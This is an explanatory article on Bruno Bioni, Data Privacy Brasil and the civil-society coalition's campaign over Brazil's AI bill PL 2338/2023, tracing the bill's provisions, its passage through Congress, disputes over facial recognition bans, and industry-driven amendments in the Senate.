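# Bruno Bioni and the civil-society campaign for Brazil's AI bill

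## The bill, the coalition and Bioni's part in both

Bruno Bioni is a Brazilian lawyer who works on data protection. In 2022 he was one of eighteen legal experts who drafted a general law on artificial intelligence for the Brazilian Senate. He co-founded and helps run Data Privacy Brasil, which has campaigned for the resulting bill in its own name and as a member of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (roughly, the Rights on the Network Coalition), an alliance of more than 50 civil-society and academic organisations.

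The experts' draft became PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill"). A bill must pass both houses of Brazil's Congress. The Senate rewrote this one, passed it in December 2024, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025.

### Where the bill came from

In early 2022 the Senate was considering three AI bills. The Chamber had already passed one of them, PL 21/2020, which set out principles and guidelines for AI. On 17 February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created a Commission of Jurists to write a single text that could replace all three. Senator Eduardo Gomes had suggested this, according to the justification Pacheco (2023) included with the resulting bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. Gomes later became the Senate's rapporteur for the bill, the legislator who writes the report and the revised text on which a committee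 votes.

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, chaired the Commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The members heard more than seventy specialists from government, business, universities and civil society, and reviewed 102 written contributions, including the coalition's. They also asked the Senate's legislative advisers for a study of AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. They submitted a final report with a draft bill on 6 December 2022, and Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023, based on the report, on 3 May 2023.

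### What the bill would do

The article numbers below refer to the bill as Pacheco introduced it. The Senate has since replaced that text with its own, so the original is the baseline for judging the later changes.

How strict the rules are depends mostly on what a system is for. Before a system goes on the market, its supplier must do a preliminary assessment and assign it a level of risk (Article 13). The supplier must keep a record if it decides that the system is not high-risk, and the supervising authority can overrule the supplier and order a fuller study.

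At the top are excessive-risk systems, which the bill prohibits. Article 14 lists three kinds:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to make people act against their own health or safety, or against the principles of the law
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a particular group, such as its age or a disability, to the same end
- universal scoring of people by the state, on their social behaviour or personality, to decide their access to goods, services and public policies.

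The ban on scoring applies only when the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate", which leaves a government some room to argue that its own scheme is neither.

Article 15 covers police use of live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. It allows this only if Congress passes a specific federal law and a judge authorises the use in an individual criminal case. Even then, the police may use it only to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to look for victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime in progress.

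High-risk systems are legal but subject to extra duties. Article 17 names fourteen high-risk uses, including hiring and firing, credit scoring, school admissions, eligibility for welfare, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and border control. The same language model could be high-risk when an employer uses it to sift job applications but not when a shop uses it to write product descriptions. Article 18 lets the authority add prohibited or high-risk uses after a public consultation if they meet at least one of nine criteria, such as the number of people affected or how hard the damage would be to undo.

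Suppose a bank's AI system turns a woman down for a loan. Under the bill, the bank should have told her before she applied that the decision was automated, what the system does and which categories of her personal data it uses (Article 7). After the refusal, she can ask for an explanation of the main factors behind it, which the bank must provide free of charge within fifteen days, a deadline it can extend once (Article 8). She can have wrong data corrected and contest the decision, including on the ground that its method is statistically unreliable (Article 9). She can also ask for a person to review it (Article 10). If human review is demonstrably impossible, the bank must find another effective way to reconsider her case.

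The rights to information and explanation apply at every level of risk. People can contest a decision and ask for human review only if it has legal effects or a significant impact on them. For decisions that are hard to reverse or could endanger life, Article 11 requires a human to make the final determination. Article 12 bans discriminatory systems, including those that disadvantage a group through seemingly neutral criteria.

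Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so the bank's system would also need an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how the system may affect people's rights and the steps to reduce the harm (Articles 22 to 26). The assessors must have technical, scientific and legal knowledge and "functional independence". The four stages of their work are preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring. They must record how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people it could reach, what tests they ran for discrimination, and what risk remains. If the harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence.

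The assessment continues for as long as the system is in use, and each update must include some consultation of interested parties. The authority keeps the conclusions, except for trade secrets, in a public database. How much an outsider would learn depends a great deal on what companies count as a trade secret, which the bill does not define.

The bill also makes the supplier or operator of a high-risk or excessive-risk system liable for damage without the victim having to prove fault. For all other systems, the bill presumes fault and the company has to disprove it. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 2% of their group's Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per infraction, and a regulator can suspend a system. Pacheco's text let the government choose the regulator. By the time the bill reached the Senate floor, it named the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, as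 coordinator of a national system of AI regulation, the news site Congresso em Foco reported.

### The path through Congress

A bill like this one has up to six stages to clear.

1. **Senate committee.** In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI and gave it 120 days, as its work plan, the Senado Federal's *Proposta Plano de Trabalho*, records. It took almost sixteen months. On 5 December 2024 it approved a substitute text by Gomes, that is, a full replacement for the bill's wording.
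2. **Senate floor.** The full Senate passed the substitute on 10 December 2024. The official log, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), names four senators who voted against. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.
3. **Chamber committee.** On 4 April 2025 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered a special committee with 34 full members, according to Congresso em Foco (2025). The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) names Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and sets out hearings first, then Ribeiro's report, then a committee vote.
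4. **Chamber floor.** All the deputies then vote on the text. In July 2026 the trade site Startupi, in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), reported that Congress had put this off until after that year's elections.
5. **Back to the Senate.** Under Article 65 of the Constitution, a bill that the second house amends returns to the first. The Senate can accept or reject the Chamber's amendments but cannot write new ones.
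6. **The president.** The president of Brazil signs the bill or vetoes all or part of it. Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each house. The text as introduced would take effect a year after publication.

At a congressional hearing on 3 August 2026, the chair noted that Ribeiro had not yet presented a report (Senado Federal, *Reunião 03/08/2026*, transcript, 2026). The bill was therefore still at the third stage, twenty months after the Senate vote.

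The fifth stage matters for the campaign because, if the Chamber passes a weaker version, the Senate can reject the amendments and send its own text to the president. Unless the Chamber rejects the bill outright, the Senate's 2024 text, with the campaigners' gains and losses, could therefore still become law.

### Data Privacy Brasil and the coalition

According to its own report on 2022 and 2023, Data Privacy Brasil started in 2018 as a school, which trains lawyers, company data protection officers and public servants. A non-profit research association followed in late 2019, with grants from the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the digital-rights group Access Now. In 2023 the two adopted a single mission and strategy, a change Data Privacy Brasil calls an "integration". It was probably less than a merger, since Data Privacy Brasil still describes them in the same report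 as two sister organisations.

The association's directors since 2023 have been Rafael Zanatta (president), Bioni (vice-president) and Mariana Rielli (deputy director). Its budget was about R$2.8 million in 2022 and R$3.8 million in 2023. Its main funders in 2023 were the Ford Foundation, Luminate, the New Venture Fund, the National Endowment for Democracy, the Brazilian Instituto Clima e Sociedade, and Google.

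Google stands out on that list because the bill would regulate companies like it. But companies of all kinds gave only R$433,900 over the two years, or 6.6% of income, down from 21% before. The association's statutes cap company donations at 30%, and outside reviewers vet any donation above R$200,000. International NGOs supplied 83.9% of the money. These are all the organisation's own figures, but they suggest that it depends much more on foreign philanthropy than on the technology industry.

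The coalition, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, is a looser and much larger body. Its *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a set of short briefings for the Chamber's committee, describes it as a collective of organisations that defend human rights in the digital environment. The briefings date its work on AI regulation to 2020, two years before the Commission of Jurists existed.

The Coalizão Direitos na Rede's case for a law relies more on inequality than a typical data protection argument would. Its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) warns that without transparency and diversity from the design stage onwards, AI systems will entrench structural discrimination and "racist and colonial perspectives". It also presents regulation as a way to support innovation and improve public administration. Data Privacy Brasil is one of more than 50 members, so a coalition document is weak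 evidence of Bioni's own views on any given article of the bill.

### Drafter and campaigner

Bioni came to the Commission as both an academic lawyer and an activist. His Tech Policy Press biography, *Bruno Bioni*, lists a doctorate in commercial law from the University of São Paulo, books on consent and on accountability in data protection, and teaching posts at the Brazilian institutions ESPM and IDP. He also holds one of the civil-society seats on the National Data Protection Council, which advises the ANPD, the authority that the Senate would put at the centre of AI oversight.

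Bioni's roles in drafting the bill and campaigning for it overlapped from the start. His first three-year term as a director of the association ended in the first half of 2023, so he was already running it while the Commission sat in 2022. Data Privacy Brasil openly lists his appointment to the Commission among the "main impacts" of its own AI project. One stated aim of the project is to influence Brazil's regulation towards a model that combines risk levels with rights. In the same report, the directors write that "one of us" took part in the Commission, and count the attempt to pass an AI law among their long-running battles.

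None of this shows how much of the bill is Bioni's work. Pacheco thanks all eighteen members by name but does not attribute any article to a particular member. Zanatta, the other director most involved in the campaign's early statements, was not a member.

Bioni's double role makes the campaign's results harder to judge. When Data Privacy Brasil defends an article that was in the bill from the beginning, it is defending text its own director helped write. If the article survives, the campaign may have saved it, or the Senate may never have seriously meant to remove it. An article added later, after the campaigners had publicly asked for it, is better evidence of influence.

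When Pacheco introduced the bill, Data Privacy Brasil welcomed it in its first response, Zanatta and Bioni's *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill*. The note quotes Bioni and identifies him as both a director of the NGO and a member of the Commission. He praises the proposal because it "avoids the trap of false trade-offs", meaning the idea that regulation would stifle innovation, and he groups Brazil with the European Union, the United States, Canada, UNESCO and the OECD.

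In the rest of the note, Zanatta and Bioni single out the sorting of systems by risk, with stricter controls on high-risk uses. They approve of the liability rules, which they compare to Brazil's 1990 consumer protection code because both protect the weaker party. They also commend the measures against discrimination, including "proxy discrimination", where a system uses something like a postcode as a stand-in for race.

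In May 2023, the official case for the bill was much the same as Data Privacy Brasil's. In his justification for the bill, Pacheco also denied that there is a "trade-off" between rights and economic development and described the individual as the most vulnerable link. Zanatta and Bioni objected to no article, and asked only that Congress discuss the bill properly with Brazilian society and put fundamental rights first.

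## Agreeing joint demands with other groups

When Zanatta and Bioni welcomed the bill in May 2023, they asked for no changes to its articles. The coalition also supported the bill but wanted several provisions the Commission of Jurists had left out, above all a ban on live facial recognition in public places. The coalition had agreed on most of these demands a year earlier, while opposing a much lighter bill, PL 21/2020.

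### Opposing PL 21/2020

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020. The Chamber hurried it through under an urgency procedure, as Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) recount in the coalition's technical note on the later bill. On 29 September 2021 the Chamber passed a substitute text by Luísa Canziani, who now chairs its committee on PL 2338/2023. The text consisted mostly of principles. It required no impact assessments, and it would generally have required people harmed by an AI system to prove that the company was at fault.

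In a September 2021 manifesto, the Brazilian software companies' association, ABES (2021), backed Canziani's text of the bill as a set of principles that balanced innovation with fundamental rights. ABES also accepted that regulation should depend on risk, so the dispute was over whether the law should impose specific duties on companies.

After Bioni spoke at a hearing of the Chamber's science and technology committee, Data Privacy Brasil (2021) tried to improve the bill's text by submitting a technical note with a table of suggested rewording. The coalition later asked for a general overhaul.

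The coalition made that case on 30 June 2022, in a submission to the Commission of Jurists. Cynthia Picolo of the research group LAPIN and André Fernandes of IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife, signed it for the coalition's AI working group, together with the coalition's executive secretary. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) argued that PL 21/2020 contained no duties, so any authority it created would have nothing to enforce. The coalition wanted binding transparency rules, a right to human review, and impact assessments at five points in a system's life, from early design to periodic checks during use. It also wanted to ban five uses of AI: facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition, and social scoring.

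The Commission's draft met the demands for impact assessments and human review, but it included only one of the five bans, a qualified ban on social scoring. The coalition was asking for more than Bioni's Commission had recommended, though he may have argued for the other bans and lost.

It is hard to say how much the campaign influenced the Senate's change of course. *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, a case study by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil-society groups, credits pressure from the coalition and others for the Senate's hearings on a replacement bill. But CIVICUS is sympathetic to the campaign, and Pacheco credited a suggestion by Senator Gomes.

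### Supporting the new bill, with conditions

By April 2023 the Senate had had the Commission's draft for four months, but no one had introduced it as a bill. In an open letter on 14 April, Coalizão Direitos na Rede dismissed PL 21/2020 as a "mere letter of principles" and asked senators to take up the Commission's text instead. Nineteen organisations signed the letter, including the coalition itself, Data Privacy Brasil and the consumer group Idec. Bioni is not among the individual signatories. Pacheco introduced the bill nineteen days after the letter was published. The letter may have helped, but he had created the Commission to get this kind of text.

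On 14 June the coalition published a letter of support for the bill as introduced. Azevedo and colleagues cite it for the view that the new bill continued the earlier debate rather than competing with the older proposals. Their technical note, which they wrote at LAPIN for the coalition, followed in August. Two people from Me Representa, another member organisation, reviewed it. Azevedo and colleagues compared the bill's wording with their own, article by article, and named facial recognition, public security, the choice of regulator and the list of prohibited uses as points that needed more work.

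One of the coalition's smaller requests was followed by a matching change to the bill. The coalition asked for a new item in Article 2, which lists the law's foundations, to protect children, adolescents, older people, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups. Pacheco's text had no such item, but Gomes's preliminary draft of April 2024, reproduced in Instituto Alana's *Inteligência Artificial para a prioridade absoluta dos direitos* (2024), included one that gave children "absolute priority". That phrase comes from Article 227 of the Constitution, so other children's rights advocates also had good reason to ask for it.

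The broadest joint text is Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Open Letter* (2024), dated 5 July. It responded to the version of the bill that Gomes had released the day before. The published list shows 58 organisations and 82 individuals, and the coalition left it open for more. The signatories included Data Privacy Brasil, Idec, the landless workers' movement MST, the Brazilian Press Association and, from outside civil society, the Workers' Party leadership in the Chamber.

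Paula Guedes signed as an individual, but Bioni did not. That February, Data Privacy Brasil had published *Temas centrais de regulação de IA* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2024), which she co-wrote with him. By August 2025 she was a contact for the coalition's AI working group, so Data Privacy Brasil and the coalition share people as well as positions.

In the letter, Coalizão Direitos na Rede supported the bill on condition that the Senate made seven changes:

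- Remove the words "with the purpose of" from the prohibitions, so that a harmful system is illegal whatever its maker intended.
- Remove the requirement that manipulative systems cause, or be likely to cause, harm.
- Delete the exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification.
- Put credit scoring back on the high-risk list, with a possible exception for fraud detection.
- Prohibit emotion recognition, predictive policing and two other uses of AI in criminal investigations.
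- Give civil society an effective role on the council that helps to oversee AI.
- Restore three articles on rights and governance from the version of 18 June.

The first five demands failed, judging by the Senate's final wording as the coalition reproduced it in 2025. The Senate kept the reference to purpose, the link to harm and the biometric exceptions, left credit scoring off the list, and classed the policing tools and emotion recognition as high-risk.

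The coalition seems to have changed its position on copyright. In 2022, Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted to keep and widen an exception in PL 21/2020 that let developers train AI on protected works, and it argued that this did not harm authors. By October 2024, it was presenting payment and consent for artists as a reason to pass the new bill. The spread of generative AI in the meantime could explain the change. Another possible reason is that groups of screenwriters, dubbing artists, comics artists and photographers had signed the July letter, and the coalition could hardly keep their support while campaigning for free use of their work.

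### The ban on live facial recognition

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them with a database, such as one of wanted people. The bill covers it under a broader term, remote biometric identification in real time in places open to the public.

Gomes's preliminary draft of 24 April 2024 dropped the condition in Pacheco's bill that Congress first pass a specific federal law. It also let the police use the technology to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants.

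On 9 May the coalition and five partners sent Gomes a joint reply. The partners were the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take My Face Out of Your Sights"), the Rede de Justiça Criminal, the criminal-science institute IBCCrim, the favela advocacy group Complexos and a research group at the federal public defenders' school. Data Privacy Brasil took part only as a member of the coalition.

In the reply, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and its partners crossed out every exception, which left a single sentence banning the technology. They mainly argued that a camera used to find one suspect has to scan everyone, however the police's purpose is limited. They also argued that the systems make more mistakes with Black people, especially Black women. They cited a mother and son whom police violently stopped in Bahia, and a football fan whom police led out of a packed stadium in Sergipe, where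 the authorities then dropped the system.

Cost was another objection. According to research by O Panóptico, which monitors facial recognition, Bahia could have bought 1,500 ambulances with the money it spent on its project. This figure comes from an ally, since O Panóptico belongs to the research centre CESeC, which signed the July letter.

The partners had more success with other parts of the same submission. The April draft banned autonomous weapons only if they lacked meaningful human control or broke humanitarian law. The partners asked for an outright ban, and the July version had one. The April draft had also replaced the list of high-risk uses with criteria for regulators to apply. The partners asked for most of the list back, and the July version restored a list that left out credit scoring. They also wanted the prohibitions to cover the development and distribution of systems as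 well as their use, and the Senate added development.

The Senate kept the facial recognition exceptions. In its July letter, Coalizão Direitos na Rede again asked for their removal, but proposed as a fallback a moratorium until Congress passed a federal law with adequate safeguards. After a year of lobbying for a stricter rule, the campaigners' minimum demand was close to what Pacheco's bill had originally said. The specialist news site Biometric Update still put the full ban in its headline, *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*.

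The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 prohibits live biometric identification except in four situations (Article 13, IV):

- a criminal investigation or trial, with a judge's prior approval, if there are reasonable signs that the person was involved, no other way to get the evidence, and the offence is not a minor one
- a search for crime victims or missing people, or a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or safety
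- a crime in progress that carries a prison sentence of more than two years, if the police tell a judge immediately
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court orders.

In its 2025 briefing on risk classification, Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued that these exceptions leave the ban with little effect, because they legalise most of what Brazilian police forces already do. The exception for warrants alone would probably let a police force run its cameras every day, since there are always people wanted on warrants. The coalition also complained of a "limbo normativo" (regulatory limbo). The bill does not say what level of risk the permitted uses carry, so it is unclear which governance duties apply to them.

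The case for police use rests on the purposes named in the exceptions. When a child is missing or an armed attacker is on the move, time matters, and a camera network can check far more faces than officers can. The Senate's text also includes real safeguards, requiring that the use be proportionate and strictly necessary and that a public official review the system's inference. But only the exception for investigations requires a judge to approve the use in advance, and the one for warrants sets no minimum level of seriousness. The case for cameras is strong for a kidnapping but much weaker for routine enforcement of court orders. A narrower list of exceptions would meet part of the coalition's objection, though not its objection to scanning everyone.

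The coalition's own replacement wording removes the exceptions, but it bans live identification only "for purposes of public security". The Senate's prohibition has no such limit, so on its face it also covers a shopping centre that scans its customers for commercial purposes. In May 2024 the coalition and its partners had proposed a ban that applied to everyone. If the Chamber adopted the 2025 wording as it stands, the rule would be stricter for the police than the Senate's, but it might be looser for private companies.

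### Consumer and children's groups

Two consumer organisations, Idec and Proteste, and one children's rights organisation, Instituto Alana, belong to the coalition, though their links to Data Privacy Brasil differ. All three appear on its June 2022 membership list and on the list that Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) sent to the Chamber's committee.

| Group | Coalition member | Signed an open letter alongside Data Privacy Brasil | Other text |
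|---|---|---|---|
| Idec (consumers) | Yes | April 2023 and July 2024 | None found |
| Proteste (consumers) | Yes | Not on either published list | None found |
| Instituto Alana (children) | Yes | Not on either published list | Own comments, May 2024 |
| Rede Não Bata, Eduque (children) | No | No | Civil-society note, August 2024 |

The July 2024 list skips four numbers, one of them about where Instituto Alana would come alphabetically, so Alana may have signed after all.

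Idec has the firmest link because it signed the same demands. The demand on credit scoring was the closest to consumers' interests. The July letter argued that people need credit to get housing and healthcare, and that scoring systems use large amounts of personal data and can discriminate. The coalition had also objected in 2022 that the fault-based liability rule in PL 21/2020 could weaken Brazil's consumer code. In July 2024 it welcomed a version that applied the code's no-fault liability to consumer cases.

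Instituto Alana made its case mainly in its own comments on the April 2024 draft. It asked Gomes to protect children's "rights and best interests" explicitly, and to put consumer protection ahead of free enterprise in the list of the law's foundations. In its joint submission the same month, the coalition proposed banning systems that exploit vulnerabilities in ways that restrict children's development, citing facial recognition in schools. The Senate did not adopt that wording.

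The network Rede Não Bata, Eduque ("Don't Hit, Educate") merely held a similar position. It signed Ação Educativa's *A Importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, which Data Privacy Brasil did not sign. In it, about three dozen groups asked for seats in AI oversight and criticised the Commission of Jurists for having no Black or Indigenous members and for not adopting the facial recognition ban.

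### The leaflet's figures

In October 2024 Coalizão Direitos na Rede published a leaflet for the general public, *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos*, under the hashtag #IAQueQueremos ("the AI we want"). It matches cases of harm with the protections in the 4 July version of the bill and calls on Congress to advance the bill. Two of the leaflet's figures are unreliable.

The leaflet states that in 2023 a faulty system denied treatment to 90% of an insurer's elderly clients. It links to an Ars Technica story about a lawsuit in which, according to the headline, the plaintiffs claim an AI system had a 90% error rate. That is an allegation, and an error rate is different from the share of clients denied treatment. If an insurer with 1,000 elderly clients refuses treatment to 100 of them and 90 of those refusals are wrong, the error rate is 90%, but only 9% of the clients were wrongly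 refused treatment.

The leaflet also warns that AI could end 27% of the jobs we know today, citing the OECD. The OECD estimated in 2023 that 27% of jobs in its member countries, which do not include Brazil, were in occupations at high risk of automation. The estimate covered all automation technologies, not just AI, and a high-risk occupation will not necessarily disappear.

Neither figure appears in the coalition's 2022 and May 2024 submissions or its 2025 briefing, so the mistakes do not affect its legal arguments, but they could still damage its credibility. Three months before the leaflet, the coalition had accused opponents of spreading falsehoods by calling PL 2338/2023 a "censorship bill". A senator's aide who followed the Ars Technica link could have accused the coalition of the same thing. The coalition gained very little by taking that risk, because it could have made its point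 without exaggerating by citing a lawsuit over elderly patients losing care to a faulty algorithm.

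## Contesting industry's changes in the Senate

By late 2024 the campaigners were mostly defending what the bill already contained. The Senate's AI committee had planned a July vote, but its chair, Carlos Viana, postponed it. Gomes, the rapporteur, presented a new text on 28 November. The committee approved a revised version on 5 December, five days before the floor vote. Senators had filed 198 amendments during the process.

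In its 3 December statement *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil accused traditional industry and the big technology platforms of seeking the "diluição" (dilution) of the bill. It named three threats: deleting the copyright chapter, exempting more of the development process, and taking recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list. Senators were also arguing over worker protections and whether regulators could add to the high-risk list.

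| Provision | Change sought | Who sought it | Text passed on 10 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright chapter | Delete it or move it to another law | Industry groups, Senator Marcos Rogério | Stays, with adjustments |
| Exemption for development | Widen it | Senators Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira | Covers work before launch, except real-world tests |
| High-risk list | Stop regulators adding to it | Senator Viana, business interests | Stays open, but regulators must justify additions |
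| Recommendation algorithms | Take them off the high-risk list | Platforms, Marcos Rogério and two other senators | Off the list |
| Worker protections | Remove them | CNI, the national confederation of industry | Only general guidelines remain |

### Copyright

The July version of the bill required developers to get artists' consent and pay them for using their work to train AI. In an April letter to senators, the music-industry group Pro-Música Brasil (2024) and other creative-industry groups had called unlicensed training a clear violation of intellectual property and asked for an exclusive right to consent. Data Privacy Brasil defended the chapter containing these requirements because it protected the "personality rights" of people whose content developers mine.

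Opponents of the copyright chapter objected mainly to its cost. The Rio Times reported that ABES and agribusiness groups urged Congress to drop the copyright rules or copy the European Union's. In the EU, developers may train on a work unless its owner objects. The groups argued that training would otherwise be more expensive and more legally uncertain in Brazil than elsewhere. The newspaper's comparison with the EU, Japan and the United States supports the claim that Brazil would be stricter, but it doesn't show how much business the country would lose.

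Marcos Rogério agreed that AI companies were violating creators' rights, but he wanted to fix this in the copyright law rather than the AI bill, because two special laws on the same subject could conflict.

Gomes kept the chapter. He accepted one late copyright amendment, partly accepted seven and rejected four, according to the record of the committee's final meeting, Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). The text that passed requires companies to compensate copyright holders but lets academic and other public institutions train AI on third-party content for research, as Laís Martins (2025) explained in Tech Policy Press in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*.

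This was the campaigners' clearest success of the five, but artists probably did more to save the chapter than the digital-rights groups did. At the final meeting a senator read out a list of artists who supported it, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres, and Gomes gave the artists special thanks.

### Exemptions for development

Gomes's text of 28 November exempted research, testing and development of AI systems before they go on the market or into service, but not testing in real conditions. He was responding to amendments by Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira and said he wanted to encourage innovation, according to Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

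Five days later, Data Privacy Brasil warned that industry wanted to exempt several stages of development and prototyping from impact assessment. Gomes then rejected Amendment 174, which would have added more exemptions, because he considered the existing one broad enough. The campaigners got the outcome they wanted on this second widening, but the first was already in the text that Data Privacy Brasil was supporting.

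A company might build a system to sift job applications and train it on its own past hiring, which favoured men. Its duties under the law would begin only when it tested the system on real applicants or put it on sale, so it would not have to look for that bias during design. This would still protect applicants, but by then the company would have chosen its data and method, and changing them would cost more. In 2022 the coalition had asked for assessments to start early in the design.

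In another concession, the same text allowed simplified rules for more kinds of project, including those that serve industrial policy or help solve "Brazilian problems", a description many companies could claim to meet. It also made the preliminary risk assessment voluntary, whereas Pacheco's bill had required it. Gomes called the assessment a "good practice" and promised incentives for companies that did it.

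The voluntary assessment may matter more than the exemption, because a company that never assesses its system may never treat it as high-risk. André Fernandes of IP.rec, a member of the coalition, complained to the news site Brasil de Fato that much of the bill had moved from rules to good practices. Data Privacy Brasil did not mention the change in its December statement.

### The high-risk list

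In June, Viana proposed deleting the regulators' power to update the high-risk list. Gomes refused, explaining in his report that new uses of AI appear faster than Congress can legislate (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 16ª Reunião*, 2024).

The idea returned in the November negotiations. Researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins warned in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato that a closed list would make the law outdated from the start. They also described how wider exemptions could leave the law's duties unchanged but apply them to few systems.

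Suppose 100 AI systems could seriously harm people's rights, and a closed list covers 40 of them. If 10 of those 40 are exempt because they are still in development, and simplified rules apply to another 15, the full duties cover only 15 systems, even though the articles on impact assessment haven't changed.

The Senate left credit scoring off the list, so a bank that used it to turn down a loan applicant would not have to do an impact assessment. Regulators could add credit scoring to an open list if they found that it met the bill's criteria, but adding it to a closed list would require Congress to pass another law.

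Gomes kept the list open, arguing that a closed list would also be unfair to businesses because companies in unlisted sectors could run equally risky systems without the same duties. According to an earlier Senado Federal report, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed in Amendment 130 to remove justice systems under human supervision from the list, but that change also failed.

But Gomes made additions harder by requiring regulators to give stronger reasons for them and by deleting large-scale use as a criterion. He explained that most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data, so the criterion would catch too many. That seems to confuse the amount of training data with how widely a system is used, which is what the criterion concerned, as Valente and Helena Martins described it. A model trained on billions of documents may serve one small office, while a simple scoring formula may affect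 millions of people.

### Recommendation algorithms

Under Article 14 of the November text, the algorithms that internet services use to select content and hold people's attention counted as high-risk. Data Privacy Brasil wanted to keep this rule because recommendation systems can harm their users. Gomes had shared some of that concern, warning in his June report that the systems used by large platforms could skew political debate and isolate people in like-minded groups.

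On 5 December he took recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list, as Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas had asked. He now called the rule "excessively generic" and a possible threat to freedom of expression. He also deleted risks to information integrity and the democratic process from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses. Regulators could still try to put the algorithms back on the list, but only on other grounds.

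Marcos Rogério asked who would decide which information had "integrity", and warned of a "ministry of truth". This is a serious objection to a vague criterion that a government could use against its critics. It is a weaker objection to the rule on recommendation algorithms, because a platform can study whether its feed harms teenagers, for instance, without a regulator ruling on whether any post is true. The rule would still pose some risk to free expression, since a platform worried about penalties might hide lawful posts.

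Laís Martins attributes the removal to lobbying by the technology industry. CIVICUS gives the same explanation but cites her article, so the two are not independent. A person interviewed by Brasil de Fato said the related cuts on information integrity were part of a deal, because Gomes's pro-Bolsonaro allies were pressing for them. Both explanations could be true, since platforms wanted fewer duties and the opposition, whose votes Gomes needed for a consensus, saw the rules as censorship.

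### Worker protections

Gomes had added a section on workers in June. In its October leaflet, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) promoted the bill partly because it would create rules to reduce the risk of mass job losses. Less than two months later, the bill no longer contained most of those protections.

According to Valente and Helena Martins, the 28 November text cut the measures against mass layoffs and the guarantee of human review for automated decisions affecting workers. They wrote that CNI had wanted the worker protections removed. Gomes added a guideline on training and professional development instead.

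Senators then proposed both weakening and strengthening the section. According to Senado Federal, Amendment 152 would have deleted even the remaining guidelines, on the ground that they created too much bureaucracy. Another proposal, *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, would have guaranteed human review when an automated system disciplines or dismisses a worker. Its sponsor cited a hiring system that Amazon abandoned after finding it was biased against women. Gomes left the section unchanged, telling the committee that it offered minimum guarantees and that the government should develop the policy further.

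Workers kept some protections. The bill still lists systems for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, and it lets people affected by high-risk systems ask for human review. A delivery driver dismissed by an app might still be able to challenge the decision under these general rules, but would have to show that they applied. The rules would do little about a company that replaced half its staff with AI.

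### Industry's case

Sympathetic senators and experts from industry-funded organisations made the technology companies' case against the bill. The companies themselves did not campaign openly, Laís Martins reported. They had damaged their reputations by fighting an earlier bill on online platforms, which Google warned about on its Brazilian homepage. In March 2024 a group of senators visited Washington and met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two of the senators later filed dozens of amendments, some with identical wording. The matching text suggests a common source but does not show that a company wrote it.

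Thirty-six Brazilian business groups, including ABES and Câmara-e.net, the e-commerce chamber, signed an open letter to Congress, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*. They argued that Brazil already had most of the law it needed. The consumer code makes suppliers liable for defective products without proof of fault, the data protection law gives people the right to have some automated decisions reviewed, and the health and banking regulators have rules for software in their own sectors. The groups warned that a central AI regulator would add bureaucracy. They asked Congress to strengthen the existing regulators and to study the economic impact of any broad AI law before voting on it.

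The letter's strongest argument is about sector regulators. The health regulator knows more about medical software than a general AI authority would, and the Senate largely accepted this point. Under Gomes's text, the ANPD coordinates the system but directly supervises only sectors that have no regulator of their own.

The claim that existing law is enough is less convincing. The right to review in the data protection law covers only decisions made solely by automated processing. If an employee approves every refusal that a system recommends, a company could argue that the right does not apply. Most of the laws in the letter's annex also do not require a company to look for discrimination before it harms anyone. The signatories also cite two global AI rankings that put Brazil 35th and 16th, but neither ranking could measure the effect of an AI law that Brazil did not yet have.

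FIEMG, the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, took a friendlier view after the Senate vote. In its guide for companies, *Privacidade em Pauta*, it wrote that the lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty and called for clear rules that protect rights without holding back innovation. It defended the Senate's decision to limit the right to human review to high-risk systems, arguing that reviewing every automated decision could be expensive and complicated.

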